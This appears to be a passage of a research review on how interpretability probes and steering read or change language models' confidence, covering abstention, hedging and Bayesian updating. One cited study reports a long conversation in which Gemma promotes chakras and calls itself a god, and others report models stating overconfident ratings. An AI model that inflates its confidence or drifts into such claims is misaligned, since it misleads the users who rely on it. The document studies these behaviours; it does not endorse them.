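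A first-order explanation is still possible. The six summaries cover only the words the model wrote. If it could have written either "JFK" or "John Kennedy", each name may have a low probability even though the model has no doubt about the person. Its confidence in the person would then differ from the token probabilities without any second evaluation. The model could also recompute its answer's probability at the line break instead of reading it from the earlier token.

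The extra 38% also need not be information about accuracy, because the ratings were slightly worse at separating right from wrong answers (AUC 0.71) than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens alone (AUC 0.75).

Kumaran found a similar gap in four models that answered multiple-choice questions. Output probabilities predicted correctness with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.80, but confidence ratings in words reached only 0.53 to 0.65. After he removed everything the ratings shared with the output probabilities, the remainder barely predicted correctness, but it still predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer. The second-order evaluation may therefore be closer to readiness to commit than to an estimate of accuracy. This readiness could still be a credence, since people can be sure of things for bad reasons, but a probe trained on correctness would then be unlikely to find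 it.

### Detecting and correcting errors

A credence should affect more than the confidence a model states. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* tests whether the signal at the line break also affects how Gemma 3 27B judges its own answers. The model saw its answers to 7,227 trivia questions, said whether each was correct, and then had a second chance to answer. It called 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong answers correct. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had called incorrect but only 27% of those it had called correct, and its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

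Among the wrong answers, output probabilities predicted the model's verdict about as well as chance, while stated confidence predicted it with an AUC of about 0.7. A probe trained on the verdicts reached 0.96 at the line break. Hiding the answer almost eliminated the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the activations at the line break in layer 30 recovered about 74% of this ability, and restoring those at the last token of the answer in layer 15 recovered about 100%. The request for a verdict follows the line break, and restoring the activations at either of two tokens in it had no effect, even though a probe could decode the verdict there.

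Removing the information at the line break alone did no harm, because the last token of the answer also carried it. At some middle layers, removing it from both places did more damage than removing it from the answer token alone. The model can therefore draw its verdict from at least two places, including the line break.

These results suggest that an evaluation made near the answer influences ratings, verdicts and revisions. This is closer to the role of a credence than an effect on ratings alone would be. But patching replaces the whole hidden state, so it can't show that a single variable affects both ratings and verdicts. Across all answers, the verdict probe's scores correlated at 0.60 with stated confidence, so the two are related but not identical.

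A probe at the line break also weakly predicted which errors the model could fix. Among 856 wrong answers that the model changed, the probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUC of 0.61. Stated confidence and the strength of the verdict were close to chance.

In a related test, the model accepted 59% of its own wrong answers but only 31% of plausible wrong answers that GPT-4o had written and the prompt attributed to "the candidate". The difference might reflect a bias toward its own answers, but we would expect some difference even without one, because a model's own errors are the wrong answers it rates most plausible.

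### Accuracy and stated confidence in different directions

A correctness probe may miss the variable behind a model's stated confidence. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked models for an answer in one prompt and for only a confidence rating in another. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each prompt, before the model wrote anything. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, one probe predicted what share of 50 attempts at a question the model would get right, explaining up to 55% of the variance. Another predicted the model's stated confidence, explaining up to 85%. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weight vectors was below 0.04 at every layer, so the vectors were almost at right angles.

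Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has an accurate internal estimate of how likely it is to be right, but that its stated confidence doesn't reflect this estimate. They used the accuracy probe to choose a target for each question and steered the model's stated confidence towards it. On competition maths, this cut Qwen's calibration error from 36 percentage points to 11, and Mistral 7B's from 35 to 3. But the targets came from the probe, so the improvement doesn't show that the model itself estimates its chance of being right.

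Two probes can have weights at right angles and still give similar readings. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, and one probe reads the first and the other reads the second. Their weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at right angles, but if the two entries rise and fall together, the probes will give similar readings on almost every question.

Miao and Ungar tested whether confidence and accuracy overlap by finding several directions for each. The most closely matched combinations of these directions had a correlation of at most 0.40. Removing ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explained variance. Confidence and accuracy therefore seem mostly separate at the end of the prompt.

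The result is less clear when Miao and Ungar define each direction as the difference between two averages. With the confidence-only prompt, the similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions rose to +0.26. When a single prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, it fell to −0.63. They think reasoning interferes with the model's representation of confidence. But they recorded these hidden states before the model wrote any reasoning, so the reversal must come from how the model processes the prompt.

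### Whether the two results conflict

Kumaran and colleagues show that a signal after the answer affects the rating. Miao and Ungar show that, before the answer, the direction that best predicts accuracy differs from the one that best predicts the rating. These findings are compatible, because a model whose ratings depend on a poor estimate of its own accuracy would produce both.

The probe positions and labels also differ. Miao and Ungar's probes read the hidden state before any answer, and their accuracy label is the share of attempts that succeed, which is a property of the question. Training on this label does not reward a probe for detecting an evaluation of one answer. Their main comparison also used a 7-billion-parameter base model, while Gemma 3 27B is larger and instruction-tuned.

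*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* makes a closer comparison, between a probe for the model's verdict and a probe for its success rate over 20 attempts. Their cosine similarity was 0.007 at the line break after Gemma's answer, so near-right angles also appear in the larger model and after the answer. The study concludes that error detection isn't a proxy for question difficulty.

Another result in the same study shows why we should be careful with such angles. The researchers trained a second verdict probe on a different task, in which the model judged how two sentences were related. This probe had a similarity of only 0.13 to the trivia verdict probe, but it predicted the trivia verdicts with an AUC of 0.93. Each of Gemma's hidden states has 5,376 entries, so very different sets of weights can give similar predictions.

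A more informative test would be to steer along a correctness direction at the line break and compare its effect on ratings with that of the confidence direction. If both directions changed the ratings in the same way, the angle between the two directions would matter little.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) provides more direct evidence that correctness probes can miss stated confidence. It reports that hidden states at the last token before the answer explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence, but separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of only 0.59. A researcher who probed only for correctness at that position would find little, even though a probe could read much of the confidence the model was about to state.

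### Changing the report without changing the belief

Steering can change what a model says about its confidence without changing its credence. Miao and Ungar built their steering vectors by asking the same question with different instructions, some of which told the model to be extremely uncertain, so the vectors may represent compliance with a request for caution. They also steered strongly, using vectors up to 75% as long as a typical hidden state, compared with 6% and 15% in Kumaran and colleagues' main experiments. This moved Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence on maths from 45% to as low as 18% and as high as 86%. Miao and Ungar don't report a comparison with random vectors, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect is specific to their direction.

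A model may also exaggerate its confidence when reporting it. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied confidently wrong answers from two models with 3 billion parameters. They replaced each wrong answer in the prompt with the right one and selected the cases where the model was much less confident in the right answer.

They traced the difference mainly to a small group of middle- and late-layer components that act at the final token before the rating. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the model's preference for high ratings over low ones.

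Replacing the activity of ten components with an average reduced Llama 3.2 3B's calibration error on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.57 to 0.018. Milder steering left a higher calibration error, 0.063, but gave a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161). The confidence ratings therefore probably separated right answers from wrong ones less well after the replacement than after the steering. The replacement may have improved calibration mostly by lowering all the ratings towards the model's overall accuracy.

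Zhao and colleagues say they measure a preference for high ratings, not the model's underlying uncertainty. The components they found could raise the model's credence or only the number it states. If the components affect only the number, suppressing them should leave the model just as likely to defend its answer when challenged.

### Hedging in ordinary sentences

Models can also express doubt in words, such as "I'm not sure, but" or "maybe". In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) had another language model score how much doubt each answer expressed. For three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they averaged the hidden states at the end of the questions that led to the most doubtful answers, then subtracted the same average for the questions that led to the least doubtful ones.

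Adding this direction while the models wrote made their answers more tentative, and subtracting it made them more assertive. The directions found using three sets of factual questions were similar in the middle and later layers, and the one from TriviaQA also worked on the other two sets. A single direction can therefore control much of a model's hedging, at least in short answers.

Ji and colleagues tested whether hedging reflects the model's uncertainty by comparing it with semantic entropy, which measures how much the model's answers differ in meaning when it is asked the same question repeatedly. If ten answers all name Canberra in different words, the semantic entropy is zero. If five name Canberra and five name Sydney, it is 1 bit. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between hedging and semantic entropy was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA.

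These correlations probably understate the connection. A model that answers "I don't know" ten times expresses a lot of doubt, but its answers all have the same meaning, so its semantic entropy is zero. Llama refused 43% of the PopQA questions, which may explain much of the very low correlation on that dataset.

Ji and colleagues then made Llama hedge more when its semantic entropy was high but its answer expressed little doubt. The table shows the percentage of Llama's responses that were wrong and confidently worded.

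| Questions | Before steering | Random vectors | Hedging direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3% | 20.1% | 19.0% |
| NQ-Open | 40.2% | 35.2% | 26.2% |
| PopQA | 33.7% | 28.8% | 21.6% |

On TriviaQA, random vectors achieved about three quarters of the reduction, so most of it came from disturbing the model in the right cases. The hedging direction clearly outperformed random vectors on the other two datasets. On average across the three datasets, correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4% and refusals rose from 19% to 28%.

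The direction may combine hedging with refusal, since Ji and colleagues note that before steering, the models rarely expressed doubt without refusing. It also comes from hidden states at the end of the question, so it may partly reflect how obscure the question is. These results show that the direction affects how the models express themselves, but not that it represents a credence. The objection about style applies less to Kumaran and colleagues' steering vector, because they checked that none of the answers in their dataset contained hedging words.

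### Whether ratings and probes measure one quantity

If stated confidence and probe outputs both measured a model's credence, they should rank its answers in roughly the same order. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compares them in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their rank correlation was only 0.086. Calibrating each measure separately for each model and set of questions raised the correlation to 0.83, but mostly because both measures then reflected how hard each set was for the model.

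The probes in this study predicted whether ten sampled answers to a question would disagree, not whether an answer was correct. The low correlation therefore doesn't directly show how well a correctness probe would match stated confidence.

The ratings were also inconsistent across formats. The researchers asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlations between these formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, far below the 0.60 minimum the researchers had set in advance for treating them as one measure.

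In the third format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. Answering with a probability p of being right earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is more than zero only if p is above two thirds. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 87% of cases, but passed on 27% of those questions. If the stated numbers were their credences, the models should have answered the questions they passed on.

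The low correlations partly reflect how little the numbers varied, and the models' small size may also contribute. Gemma 3 27B's ratings of the same answers on the same scale correlated at 0.63 between two separate runs. When a correctness probe disagrees with a model's stated confidence, the stated confidence may therefore be the worse measure of the model's credence, so the disagreement alone is only weak evidence against the probe.

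## Experiments on abstention

A model that acts on its credence should decline to answer when that credence is low and a wrong answer would be much worse than no answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found low probe scores before "I don't know" replies, which fits this pattern, but a model can also decline for reasons unrelated to its confidence in any answer.

### Refusals that depend on recognising a name

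A model may refuse because it doesn't recognise the person or thing a question is about. Javier Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to find features that respond to whether a model can recall facts about something. One feature, for example, detects athletes the model recognises. Steering with these features made the model refuse questions about people it recognised, and invent facts about unknown people when it would otherwise have refused.

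*Do I Know This Entity?* describes these features as a form of self-knowledge, because they represent what the model can do. But recognising a name is different from being confident in an answer. A football fan may recognise a player's name without knowing where he went to school. A feature that responds only to the name also can't favour one answer to the question over another.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model has a "can't answer" circuit that is active by default and leads to refusal, and features for known entities suppress it. The researchers suggest that many hallucinations occur because these features suppress the circuit when they shouldn't. For instance, a model might recognise the footballer and so name a school without knowing which one he attended.

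A correctness probe that learned to detect famous names could therefore seem to read a credence. Steering along its direction would change how often the model refuses, even if the model had no particular degree of confidence in its answer. To support the credence reading, an experiment has to show that abstention depends on both the model's confidence in an answer and how much confidence the situation requires.

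### Predicting when a model will abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* treats abstention as a two-stage process in which the model forms a degree of confidence, then a decision policy compares it with a threshold. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers.

In Phase 1, the models had to pick one of the four options. The researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave its chosen answer, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. In Phase 2, they added a fifth option that let the model abstain. They also told the model in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer among the options and that it was better to be safe than sorry, although every question did have a correct option.

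GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right in Phase 1. In Phase 2 it abstained on 56.6% and got 69.1% of the rest right. The researchers then modelled its abstentions with a logistic regression on its Phase 1 confidence:

Pr(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty)

Difficulty is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o got the question right, with the options in a different order each time. The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the sum in brackets is zero, which for GPT-4o happens at a confidence of about 77%. Near this threshold, the probability of abstaining falls gradually, by about 12 percentage points for a ten-point increase in confidence.

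The 77% threshold is uncertain because it depends on which variables the regression includes. With confidence as the only predictor, β₀ is 2.746 and β₁ is −4.871, so the threshold is 2.746 / 4.871, or about 56%.

The researchers also tested whether two other factors influenced GPT-4o's abstentions. One was a retrieval score, which measures how closely Wikipedia text found by a search matches the question. The other was a set of ten numbers from a small embedding model that summarise the question's wording. On a common scale, the effect of confidence was 0.99, about ten times as large as the effect of difficulty, the retrieval score or any of the ten numbers.

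This comparison probably overstates confidence's advantage over the other predictors, because they are crude. The search failed for 320 of the 1,000 questions, and all 320 received a retrieval score of zero. The ten numbers captured only 23% of the variation in the embeddings. Confidence also leaves much of GPT-4o's behaviour unexplained. On a measure of fit where 0 means predicting no better than the overall abstention rate does and 1 means predicting perfectly, confidence alone scored 0.11 and all the predictors together scored 0.14.

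Name recognition is unlikely to explain the confidence measured here. In Gemma, probes at the last token of the question, which comes before the options, could not predict the model's confidence at all. Probes at the end of the prompt could, so the signal seems to arise as the model processes the options.

### Steering and instructed thresholds

Phase 3 tested whether changing Gemma's hidden states would change how often it abstained. The researchers ranked trials by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. They took 25 trials with a large gap and 25 with a small one, all with right answers, and used the difference between the two groups' average hidden states as a steering vector.

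Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of 500 new questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered differed much less, at 59.2% under the low-confidence steering and 53.7% under the high-confidence steering. These figures imply that about half of the answers the model gave under high-confidence steering but withheld under low-confidence steering were right. The model was therefore not very good at choosing which answers to withhold, but this doesn't count against the view that steering changed its credence, because a credence can be a poor guide to the truth.

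Using mediation analysis, the researchers estimated that 67% of the steering's effect came from confidence moving from the abstain option to the real answers, and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. These shares and the remaining direct effect don't add up to exactly 100% because the outcome is a yes-or-no choice modelled with a logistic function.

In Phase 4, the researchers used instructions to change the policy. They told each model to privately estimate the chance that its answer was right and to answer only if that chance exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, and Phase 1 confidence still helped to predict abstention. For GPT-4o, adding confidence to a regression on the threshold alone raised the measure of fit from 0.11 to 0.24.

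In the table, the weight on confidence is the number of points the instructed threshold must rise to offset a one-point rise in confidence. The last column gives the instructed threshold at which a model with 80% confidence is equally likely to answer or abstain. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a weight of 1 and a value of 80% in the last column.

| Model | Abstention in Phase 2 | Threshold in Phase 2 | Weight on confidence, Phase 4 | Switching point at 80% confidence, Phase 4 |
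|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 1.80 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 0.66 | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 1.05 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 1.49 | 67% |

All four models abstained more often than the instruction required at this level of confidence, and only DeepSeek came close to following it. The original wording had little effect on Gemma. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%, so Gemma's result shows that it can follow such an instruction, not that it usually does.

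Phase 4 is still the best evidence in the study that confidence and policy are partly separate. A credence should help determine the model's choice at every threshold, and the confidence that the researchers measured before mentioning any threshold did so.

### Confidence or an inclination to abstain

The steering result is harder to interpret because the vector may partly encode the choice to abstain. The model answered in all 50 trials, so the vector doesn't simply contrast answering with abstaining. But the model came closer to abstaining in the low-confidence group, where the best answer had an average probability of 0.29 and the abstain option 0.27, compared with 0.64 and 0.12 in the high-confidence group. Adding the vector may therefore directly change how likely the model is to abstain.

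The mediation analysis has a similar problem. Gemma always picks the most probable option, so it abstains when the abstain option is more probable than the top-ranked answer. The measure of redistributed confidence is the change in the difference between those two probabilities. It must therefore be nonzero whenever steering makes Gemma switch between answering and abstaining, whatever the reason for the switch.

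Suppose the best answer has a probability of 0.37 and the abstain option 0.25, which are Gemma's averages without steering. The other three answers share the remaining 0.38. Now suppose a vector does nothing except double the weight of the abstain option. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, we get:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 0.37 | 0.37 / 1.25 ≈ 0.30 |
| Other three answers together | 0.38 | 0.38 / 1.25 ≈ 0.30 |
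| Abstain | 0.25 | 0.50 / 1.25 = 0.40 |
| Best answer's share among the four answers | 49% | 49% |

The model now abstains, and the gap between the best answer and the abstain option has fallen by about 0.22. The analysis would count this as redistributed confidence, even though the model still favours the best answer over the other three by exactly as much. The 67% therefore can't show that steering changed the model's confidence in its answer.

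*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* gives a reason to be cautious about these probabilities. In Phase 4, the probabilities of the real answers already reflected the instructed threshold, so the researchers used Phase 1 confidence to model the decisions. But they built the steering vector and the mediation analysis from probabilities in prompts that offered the abstain option. They defend this choice for the vector by arguing that it should come from the context in which it will be used.

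The 50 trials were balanced across the four answer positions, so the vector doesn't just favour one option number. The researchers repeated the mediation analysis with question difficulty included, measured first by GPT-4o's success rate and then by Gemma's. The share attributed to confidence was about 71% both times, so differences in difficulty don't explain the result.

None of these controls separates confidence from an inclination to abstain. To do that, the researchers could have checked whether steering changes the best answer's share among the four real answers. They calculate this share when they compare Phases 1 and 2, but don't report it for steering. They also report no comparison with random vectors of the same length, and no test of whether steering changes stated confidence or any other behaviour that a credence should guide.

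The study also tested a correctness probe at the end of the Phase 1 prompt, where it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers removed from the probe's scores everything that option probabilities and stated confidence could explain. What remained predicted later abstention no better than chance (AUC 0.51). The hidden states themselves still predicted abstention after the same adjustment (AUC 0.77) and after further controls for difficulty and wording (AUC 0.75). They therefore contain information related to abstention that neither the two confidence measures nor the correctness probe captures. The researchers leave open what that information is.

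### Commitment and correctness

In Kumaran's study of commitment, each model rated its confidence before being told that it could later withhold its answer, so the option to abstain was not part of the confidence measure.

For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated one AUC for separating right from wrong answers and another for separating answers the model committed to from those it withheld. The table gives the results for four models on factual questions with four options. The models rated their confidence on a scale of ten verbal labels.

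| Model | Stated confidence: right or wrong | Stated confidence: commit or abstain | Output probability: right or wrong | Output probability: commit or abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted accuracy in all four models. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the AUC for the decision was on average 0.16 higher than the AUC for accuracy. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern in 15 of 16 tests, including on very hard questions with free-form answers. The two AUCs for output probability were about equal on average, although they differed clearly for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o (see the table).

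Kumaran points out that stated confidence could still be an estimate of accuracy despite a gap of this kind. Suppose a model has a perfectly calibrated credence of 0.9 in each of 100 answers and 0.6 in each of another 100, and withholds the second group. Its credence predicts its decisions with an AUC of 1. But 10 answers in the first group are wrong and 60 in the second are right, so its credence predicts accuracy with an AUC of only 0.70.

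He therefore relies on the part of stated confidence that output probability can't explain. This part predicted the decision (median AUC 0.64) but not accuracy (0.49). He argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of accuracy, this part would be noise and would predict neither. He concludes that stated confidence also contains a separate component tied to commitment.

This inference depends on where the noise comes from. If it enters only when the model reports its confidence, it shouldn't affect the decision. But the model's credence may also be wrong. Suppose the evidence gives each of two answers a 0.7 chance of being right, and the model has a credence of 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other for no good reason. If it answers only when its credence is above 0.7, it will give the first answer and withhold the second. The errors of +0.1 and −0.1 then predict its decisions but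 not its accuracy, which is the pattern Kumaran found. His result could therefore come from errors in the model's credence, and he accepts that a subjective estimate can count as confidence without being well calibrated.

### A decision in the hidden states

Kumaran also trained probes on the hidden state of Gemma 4 31B at the token right after its answer, before the prompt mentioned abstention. A probe predicting whether the model would later abstain reached an AUC of 0.94, while a probe predicting whether the answer was correct reached 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost exactly at right angles. At the last token of the question, the AUCs were 0.68 and 0.53. Much of the information about the decision therefore appears only after the model has seen the options and its answer. Gemma 3 27B gave similar results after the answer, at 0.95 and 0.64.

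A correctness probe at this position would therefore miss most of what predicts whether the model keeps its answer. The decision probe is a better starting point for finding a state that guides behaviour, but its labels record what the model chose, so it may be detecting the choice rather than a belief behind it.

The decision probe's readings in Gemma 4 formed two clusters. The smaller held 15.7% of the trials, close to the 15.3% on which the model abstained. This pattern looks more like a yes-or-no decision than a graded credence. But the probe had learned to separate abstentions from answers, which would tend to split its readings into two clusters.

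To test for a causal effect, Kumaran built one steering vector from trials with high and low stated confidence and another from trials with high and low output probability. He then removed from each vector its component along the other. He built the vectors from hidden states at the token after the answer, but added them at the end of the later prompt, where the model chose whether to commit.

Steering towards low stated confidence increased abstention, and steering towards high stated confidence reduced it slightly. The second effect may have been smaller because Gemma 4's abstention rate was already low. Steering with the vector for output probability also changed abstention.

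This experiment partly answers the objection to the earlier steering study. The vectors come from prompts with no abstain option, so they can't encode the probability of abstaining. They could still encode a general tendency towards caution, which might affect both the ratings and the later decision. Kumaran reports no comparison with random vectors here either, and he chose the steering strength, 12% of the hidden state's length, because it was the smallest that had a reliable effect. Opposite vectors moved abstention in opposite directions, which merely disturbing the hidden state would not easily explain, but the effect in one direction was small.

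### Credence, threshold or both

Readiness to commit can combine a credence with a threshold. In the simplest case:

readiness = credence − threshold

Suppose a model answers medical questions only when its credence is at least 0.8, and film questions when it is at least 0.5. Its credence is 0.9 in its answer about a drug dose and 0.6 in its answer about a film's date. Its readiness to answer, meaning its credence minus the threshold, is 0.1 in both cases. If the model's stated confidence tracks credence, it should be higher for the dose. If it tracks readiness, it should be the same for both.

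When the threshold is the same for every question, credence and readiness put the answers in the same order, so an AUC can't distinguish them. Kumaran gave each model the same instructions for all the questions in a set. His results therefore don't separate the two unless the model was stricter about some questions than others, which he didn't test. The models' ratings seem most plausibly to reflect a blend of credence and readiness, since they come in degrees and contain some information about accuracy, but predict the decision to answer or abstain better than they predict accuracy.

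A better test would change the penalty for an error, which should change the threshold but not the credence. Kumaran did repeat the experiment without the warning in the abstention prompt, and GPT-4o's abstention rate on the factual questions fell from 72% to 35%. But the model had already rated its confidence by then, so removing the warning couldn't change the ratings. The warning also combined a reason for a lower credence (some questions had no correct option) with a reason for a higher threshold (it was better to be safe).

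A cleaner experiment would vary only the penalty for a wrong answer and announce it before the model rates its confidence. If the ratings and the confidence probed from the hidden state after the answer reflect a credence, they should stay the same as the penalty rises, while the model abstains more often. If they reflect readiness to commit to an answer, they should fall.

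## Whether evidence in the prompt moves the decoded confidence as it should

A higher penalty for mistakes should leave a model's credence unchanged, as should irrelevant text, while evidence should raise or lower it. Bayes' rule gives the right size for the change:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Evidence should multiply the odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio. The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.30 that a liquid is an acid, then reads a test result that is four times as likely if the liquid is an acid as if it is not. The odds should rise from 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43 to about 1.71, so the credence should rise to 1.71 / 2.71 ≈ 0.63. A result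 four times as likely if the liquid is not an acid should lower the credence to about 0.10, and a result equally likely either way should leave it at 0.30.

### How context can mislead a probe

Researchers usually train correctness probes on prompts that contain little more than a question. Adding evidence makes the prompt longer and changes its style, which can change the hidden state for reasons unrelated to belief. Suppose adding any paragraph, whatever its content, shifts every hidden state by the same vector, and this raises the probe's log-odds by 1. A decoded confidence of 0.30 would then become 0.54, and 0.50 would become 0.73. A researcher who tested only supporting evidence would mistake this shift for a sensible update.

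Comparing a probe's scores for two opposite answers in the same context removes a uniform shift like this, but what the probe's direction represents can still change. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. When the prompt included an "opposite day" instruction and examples of reversed answers, the probe began to score the non-factual answers higher. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 12%, so the probe may have been tracking which answer was appropriate in context.

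The researchers then added opposite-day prompts to the training data, so that the probe had to favour factual answers in both settings. During long conversations, this probe's scores for general facts stayed about the same, but its scores reversed on questions about the conversation's topic. One conversation showed the model promoting the power of chakras and finally calling itself a god. The probe's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions stayed at 95%.

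Lampinen and colleagues think role-play explains the conversation's effect better than a change in the model's beliefs does. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the probe's scores swung back and forth with the speaker, as would be expected if the model were playing both parts rather than weighing the arguments. Openly fictional stories also had much less effect than conversations in which the model seemed to have taken part. A probe's score may therefore rise after evidence because the model is playing someone who accepts that evidence.

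### Supporting, contradicting and irrelevant premises

Schouten and colleagues tested how premises affect probes trained to predict whether a claim is true, rather than whether a model's own answer is correct. They used two sets of claims. SNLI describes pictures the model can't see, so the premise is its only evidence. EntailmentBank contains school science, where the model may already know the answer. Each prompt called the premise and the claim "correct" or "incorrect", and the researchers combined the probe's outputs for the two versions of the claim:

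score = ½ × (1 + output for "correct" − output for "incorrect")

The premise effect is the score with the premise minus the score without it. Subtracting largely cancels any uniform shift in the scores. To measure sensitivity to irrelevant text, the researchers replaced the premise with random characters or an unrelated premise, and divided the size of the resulting change in score by the premise effect. A result of 0 means the probe ignores the irrelevant text, and 1 means this text moves the score as far as the real premise does.

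The table gives average scores and errors for logistic regression probes on two Llama 2 models, at the layer where each probe was most accurate. Without a premise, the average score was about 0.50 in every row.

| Claims and model | Probe trained with premises? | Premise supports claim | Premise contradicts claim | Error, random characters | Error, unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, 7B | no | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
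| EntailmentBank, 7B | yes | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| EntailmentBank, 13B | no | 0.70 | 0.31 | 1.80 | 1.45 |
| EntailmentBank, 13B | yes | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| SNLI, 7B | no | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| SNLI, 7B | yes | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| SNLI, 13B | no | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| SNLI, 13B | yes | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

On average, relevant premises moved the scores in the right direction, even for probes trained without premises. But for three of the four such probes, random characters changed the score about as much as a relevant premise did, or more. The larger model did worse than the smaller one on EntailmentBank and better on SNLI.

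These errors don't mean that nonsense makes claims look true, because the measure ignores the direction of the change. They may be high partly because some relevant premises had little effect, such as when the model already knew the fact. Schouten and colleagues reduce this problem by leaving out extreme values. Even so, when random characters change the decoded confidence as much as a relevant premise does, the change is hard to explain as an update of a credence.

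Training with premises reduced the errors, most of all on EntailmentBank. However, a probe trained this way may have learned to detect whether a claim fits the text before it, and a claim can fit a text that the model doesn't believe. The results for denied premises on SNLI also suggest this. For the 7B model, supported claims averaged 0.90 when the prompt affirmed the description and 0.81 when it labeled the same description incorrect. The model couldn't see the picture, so it had no other grounds for accepting the description. On EntailmentBank, denying the premise lowered the average from 0.92 to 0.60, which is more reasonable.

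The probes in the table worked best at layers 15 to 23. In the 7B model, Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was accurate but ignored the premises, and so no sign of a layer that represents the model's opinion separately from the context. In OLMo 7B, instruction tuning made the scores in later layers depend more on whether the prompt affirmed or denied the premise. The tuning may have made the model more likely to treat statements in the prompt as true.

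They also tested whether the model uses the probe's direction in inference. In layers 8 to 14 of the 13B model, they moved the hidden states of affirmed premises towards falsehood. The probe's scores fell by up to about ten percentage points for claims that followed from those premises and rose for claims that contradicted them. Because they edited the premise and the probe read the later claim, the model's own processing must have carried the effect from one to the other. This is some of the best evidence that models use a truth direction when they relate statements to each other. But they measured the effect with the probe, so the result doesn't show that the edit changed the model's output.

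### The size of the update

A credence can move in the right direction and still move too little. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by comparing changes in a model's log-odds with log likelihood ratios. In one example, the log-odds came from how probable the model found "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" as a speaker's favourite author, before and after the speaker expressed a preference for social observers. The likelihood ratio came from how probable the same model found that remark given each author.

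If a model updated perfectly, plotting its actual changes against the expected ones would give a line with a slope of 1. In the ten models for which Imran and colleagues give detailed results, with up to 15 billion parameters, the slopes were between 0.30 and 0.48. Llama 3.1 8B had a slope of 0.46. With two options and a likelihood ratio of 4, a model with that slope would move from 0.30 to about 0.45 instead of the correct 0.63. Larger models generally did better, but even the best moved in the expected direction only 76% of the time. These results come from output probabilities, which Imran and colleagues acknowledge may not match the beliefs a model acts on.

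Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, made a similar comparison using probes. Their models played repeated games against an opponent of one of two types, and linear probes predicted the type from the hidden state before each move. If one type plays action A 80% of the time and the other plays it 20%, seeing A once should multiply the odds of the first type by 4. In Llama 3.1 70B, the decoded updates were about the right size in early rounds but too small later. By round 10, their correlation with the correct updates had fallen to less than half its initial value.

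Part of this decline could come from the probe. A likelihood ratio of 4 moves a credence from 0.30 to 0.63, but from 0.94 only to 0.98. If the hidden state represents the probability itself, a linear probe that converts it to log-odds will make updates near 0 or 1 look too small. The model might then be updating correctly late in the game even though the decoded updates are too small.

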